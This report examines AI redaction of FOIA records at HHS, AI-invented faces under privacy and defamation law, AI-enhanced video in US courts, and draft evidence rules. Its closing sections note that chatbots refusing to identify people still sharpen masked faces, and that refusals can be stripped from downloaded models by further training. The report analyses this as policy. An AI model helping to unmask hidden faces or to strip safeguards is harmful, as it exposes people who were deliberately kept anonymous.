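The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is testing software that proposes redactions in records requested under the Freedom of Information Act. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* describes the results ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the US administration's name for AI). The software processed 13,089 pages in 8 hours and 4 minutes and applied 148,813 redactions, about 11 per page. In another test, it processed 44,811 pages in a little over 19 hours.

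*HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* (Robles, 2026) reported on the pilot on 30 November. Other departments are adopting similar software. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a Google tool, the Interior Department uses Microsoft's, and the Justice Department uses tools from Veritone.

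HHS says the records submitted for its review had an error rate below 5%, and that no name, personal address or identifying number was left visible in the pages people checked by hand. It doesn't say how many pages they checked, how it chose them or what counts as an error. Both results could be true if, for example, most of the errors were unnecessary redactions.

The 5% limit would allow about 7,400 errors in the 13,089 pages if it applies to individual redactions, or errors on about 650 pages if it applies to pages. The result of the manual check is also hard to interpret without knowing how many pages people checked. If they checked 500 random pages and found no missed names, as many as 78 of the 13,089 pages could still contain one, at the usual 95% confidence level.

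According to HHS, human analysts review and approve all of the software's suggestions. This should catch many unnecessary redactions, but analysts will find names the software missed only by reading the rest of the page. At five seconds each, one person would need about 207 hours to approve 148,813 suggestions, so the 8 hours that HHS reports can cover only the software's work.

An average error rate also counts all mistakes equally. An unnecessary redaction may hide a word or a sentence from the reader, while a missed name can reveal who has an illness. If the software hides 99 of the 100 mentions of a patient's name in a file, the remaining one still identifies the patient and probably shows whose name is under the other 99 boxes.

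A more useful figure would be the share of people whose names the software hid everywhere. Oh and colleagues averaged their results across people for a similar reason. The HHS software identifies duplicate records, which could help prevent a name hidden in one copy from being visible in another.

### Whether an invented face is personal data

An invented face can be personal data even though it isn't a picture of the person it is supposed to show, because information doesn't have to be true to be personal data. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected, which would make little sense if the law covered only true information.

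In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. The Minneapolis case took place in the United States, where the GDPR doesn't normally apply, but it shows how the test might work. The fake face was linked to the officer, Jonathan Ross, by its purpose, since users made it to show what he looked like. Once people attached the name Steve Grove to the face, it was also linked by its effect to the gun-shop owner of that name. The argument is weaker for a face that nobody has linked to a particular person.

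The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so someone who makes such a picture and keeps it at home is probably exempt. Posting it publicly generally removes that exemption.

Under US defamation law, a private individual generally has to prove that someone made a false statement of fact about them to others, was at least negligent, and harmed their reputation. A generated face with no name may not count as a statement about anyone unless people recognise someone in it. A caption naming Grove as the man who shot Renee Good is clearly a statement about him, and its author would be easier to sue than the company whose tool generated the face.

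A case about text shows how difficult it can be to sue the company. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI had warned users that the chatbot could be wrong, and the journalist who received the answer didn't believe it. Many people did believe the Minneapolis pictures, so a court might decide a case about them differently.

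### AI-enhanced images in court

On 29 March 2024, a court in Washington State made the first major US ruling on AI-enhanced video, in *State v. Puloka*. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on a phone, and the defence wanted to show the jury a version sharpened with Topaz Video AI.

In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch writes that the defence's expert at the hearing was a film-maker with no forensic training, who didn't know what videos the developers had used to train the tool or whether it used generative AI. A forensic video analyst testified for the prosecution that the tool had increased the number of pixels about 16-fold, adding information that wasn't in the original and removing some that was.

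The court applied the *Frye* test, under which the relevant scientific community must generally accept a new technique. Many film-makers use Topaz, according to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, but the judge decided that the relevant community was forensic video analysts. They had not accepted the tool or peer-reviewed it, and they could not reproduce its results. The judge also thought the video might confuse the jury and lead to a "trial within a trial" about the model.

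According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the unaltered video was already in evidence, so the jury could still see it. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024.

Resch, who writes for defence lawyers, argues that courts should exclude such enhancement unless the side offering it can prove it is reliable. Jurors tend to believe what they see, and nobody can cross-examine a model. Resch also found no public forensic studies of how often consumer tools invent a face or show a hand in the wrong position.

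Some of Resch's other arguments are weaker. The proposed cross-examination emphasizes that about 15 of every 16 pixels in the Puloka video were new, but ordinary enlargement by the same factor adds the same proportion. The important difference is that a generative model bases the new pixels partly on its prior, not only on nearby pixels. Resch also cites the proof by Cohen and colleagues that there is a trade-off between realism and accuracy. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it can't establish that a particular tool invented a particular detail.

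Making the tool reproducible would not be enough either. If analysts fixed its random settings, they could get the same picture every time, including the same false scar.

The best argument for admitting some enhanced video is that people can test the method. A laboratory could film volunteers and known number plates with the same type of phone in similar light, enhance the videos with the same version of the tool, and count the errors. The court would then have an error rate, which the defence's expert in Puloka could not provide. The test would have to match the purpose of the evidence, because a tool that reliably shows which way a car turned may still misrepresent the driver's appearance.

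Excluding all AI-enhanced evidence could also hurt innocent defendants. In Puloka, the defence wanted to use the enhanced video. Some methods recover real evidence by combining frames, as Positive Security did with a pixelated account number. Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reported that leaders of the American Bar Association's Litigation Section supported the ruling but expected that courts might eventually accept similar technology.

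As of December 2025, Resch knew of no published US decision that approved generative enhancement as trial evidence. But Sandra Ristovska, who directs the Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, says in the university's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025) that some judges allow AI-enhanced video and others don't. Ristovska also worries that only some parties can afford the enhancement, and that people will trust a face recognition match from a poor picture because a computer produced it.

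*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes a later ruling on a related problem, *State v. Amyda*, in which the Iowa Supreme Court held that a defendant could not exclude a video merely by suggesting that it might be a deepfake. The victim had recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the defendant had no evidence that anyone had altered the recording.

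In September 2026 an Arizona appeals court threw out a manslaughter sentence because the judge had relied on an AI-generated video in which the dead victim seemed to speak. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) notes that the figure in the video began by explaining that AI had created it. The court still found the video unreliable. The same objection might apply to an enhanced face, since jurors who are told that AI sharpened it still don't know which features are real.

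### Proposed evidence rules

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules for US federal courts, has drafted a Rule 707 for AI evidence that a party presents without an expert. The party would ordinarily have to provide one to explain how the system produced a reliable result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. Under the draft commentary, judges should consider whether the tests resembled the case and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system.

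These are sensible questions to ask about an enhanced picture. But the rule wouldn't have covered the Puloka video even in a federal court, because the defence did present an expert. Rule 702, the existing rule on expert evidence, would have applied instead, and it sets the same reliability standards.

The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c) for evidence that may be a deepfake. Anyone who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item would first have to present evidence of this. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The rule could help against a picture that someone sharpened with AI without disclosing it. For example, a lawyer could point to a wristwatch that appears only in the sharpened version, like the one in the Utah sheriff's post. If the other side discloses that it used AI, the dispute is about accuracy, which Rules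 702 and 707 address better.

Neither draft is in force. The committee decided in May 2026 to study both further, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years away. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes plans for a symposium in October 2026 on whether the courts need either rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

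One reason for the delay is that only 15 of the judges who answered a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues. That number doesn't measure how often courts see enhanced pictures, which lawyers may not think of as deepfakes.

### Refusals, labels and removal

A chatbot that refuses to identify a person in a photograph may still draw a face under a mask. In 2023 OpenAI reported that an image-processing version of GPT-4 refused 98% of requests to identify people. Two years later, ChatGPT sharpened the face of the suspect in the Kirk shooting for DW's fact-checkers.

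The main providers have broad rules that could cover unmasking. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bans using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Google's policy of December 2024 bans using biometric data without legally required consent. xAI, which makes Grok, has prohibited violations of privacy. It's unclear how such rules apply to an invented face, which may not be anyone's likeness or contain anyone's biometric data.

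Refusing every request to sharpen a face would also block harmless uses, such as repairing an old family photograph. A black box or mosaic over a face is a fairly clear sign that somebody meant to hide it, so a provider could refuse to fill those in and still allow people to repair scratches. Blur is more ambiguous, because it may come from a privacy tool or a shaky hand.

Bellingcat tested only Grok. A proper comparison would give several tools the same faces, hidden in different ways, and vary the wording of the request. It should also include ordinary damaged photographs, because a tool that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

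Labels can help people who see the picture later. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it, and requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this. But the marking duty exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input. The maker of a photo enhancer might claim this exemption, although replacing most of a face is hard to describe as standard editing.

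A watermark is useful only if the person checking the picture has software that can detect it, as Gemini's mistake about the Minneapolis fake shows. Someone can also post a screenshot, which removes any label stored in the file's metadata.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't cover an ordinary portrait that falsely shows a shop owner as a killer. In the EU, someone who finds such a picture of themselves on a website may be able to demand its erasure under the GDPR.

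### Models that people run themselves

A chatbot's refusals come partly from its training and partly from filters on the provider's computers. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without those filters, and further training can weaken or remove its trained refusals. The developer can't recall downloaded copies or see what people do with them.

Many face restoration programs, including GFPGAN and DiffBIR, are free to download. They can sharpen a poor picture without a written request, such as "unmask this woman", that would show the user's purpose. The researchers who attacked number plates and blurred faces also mostly trained or ran their own programs, so a stricter chatbot would not have stopped them.

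Refusals still matter because most people don't run their own models. A stricter chatbot on X would probably prevent many casual fakes, but it would do little to stop an employer or police force that has photographs of its suspects from training a recogniser on blurred copies of those photographs.
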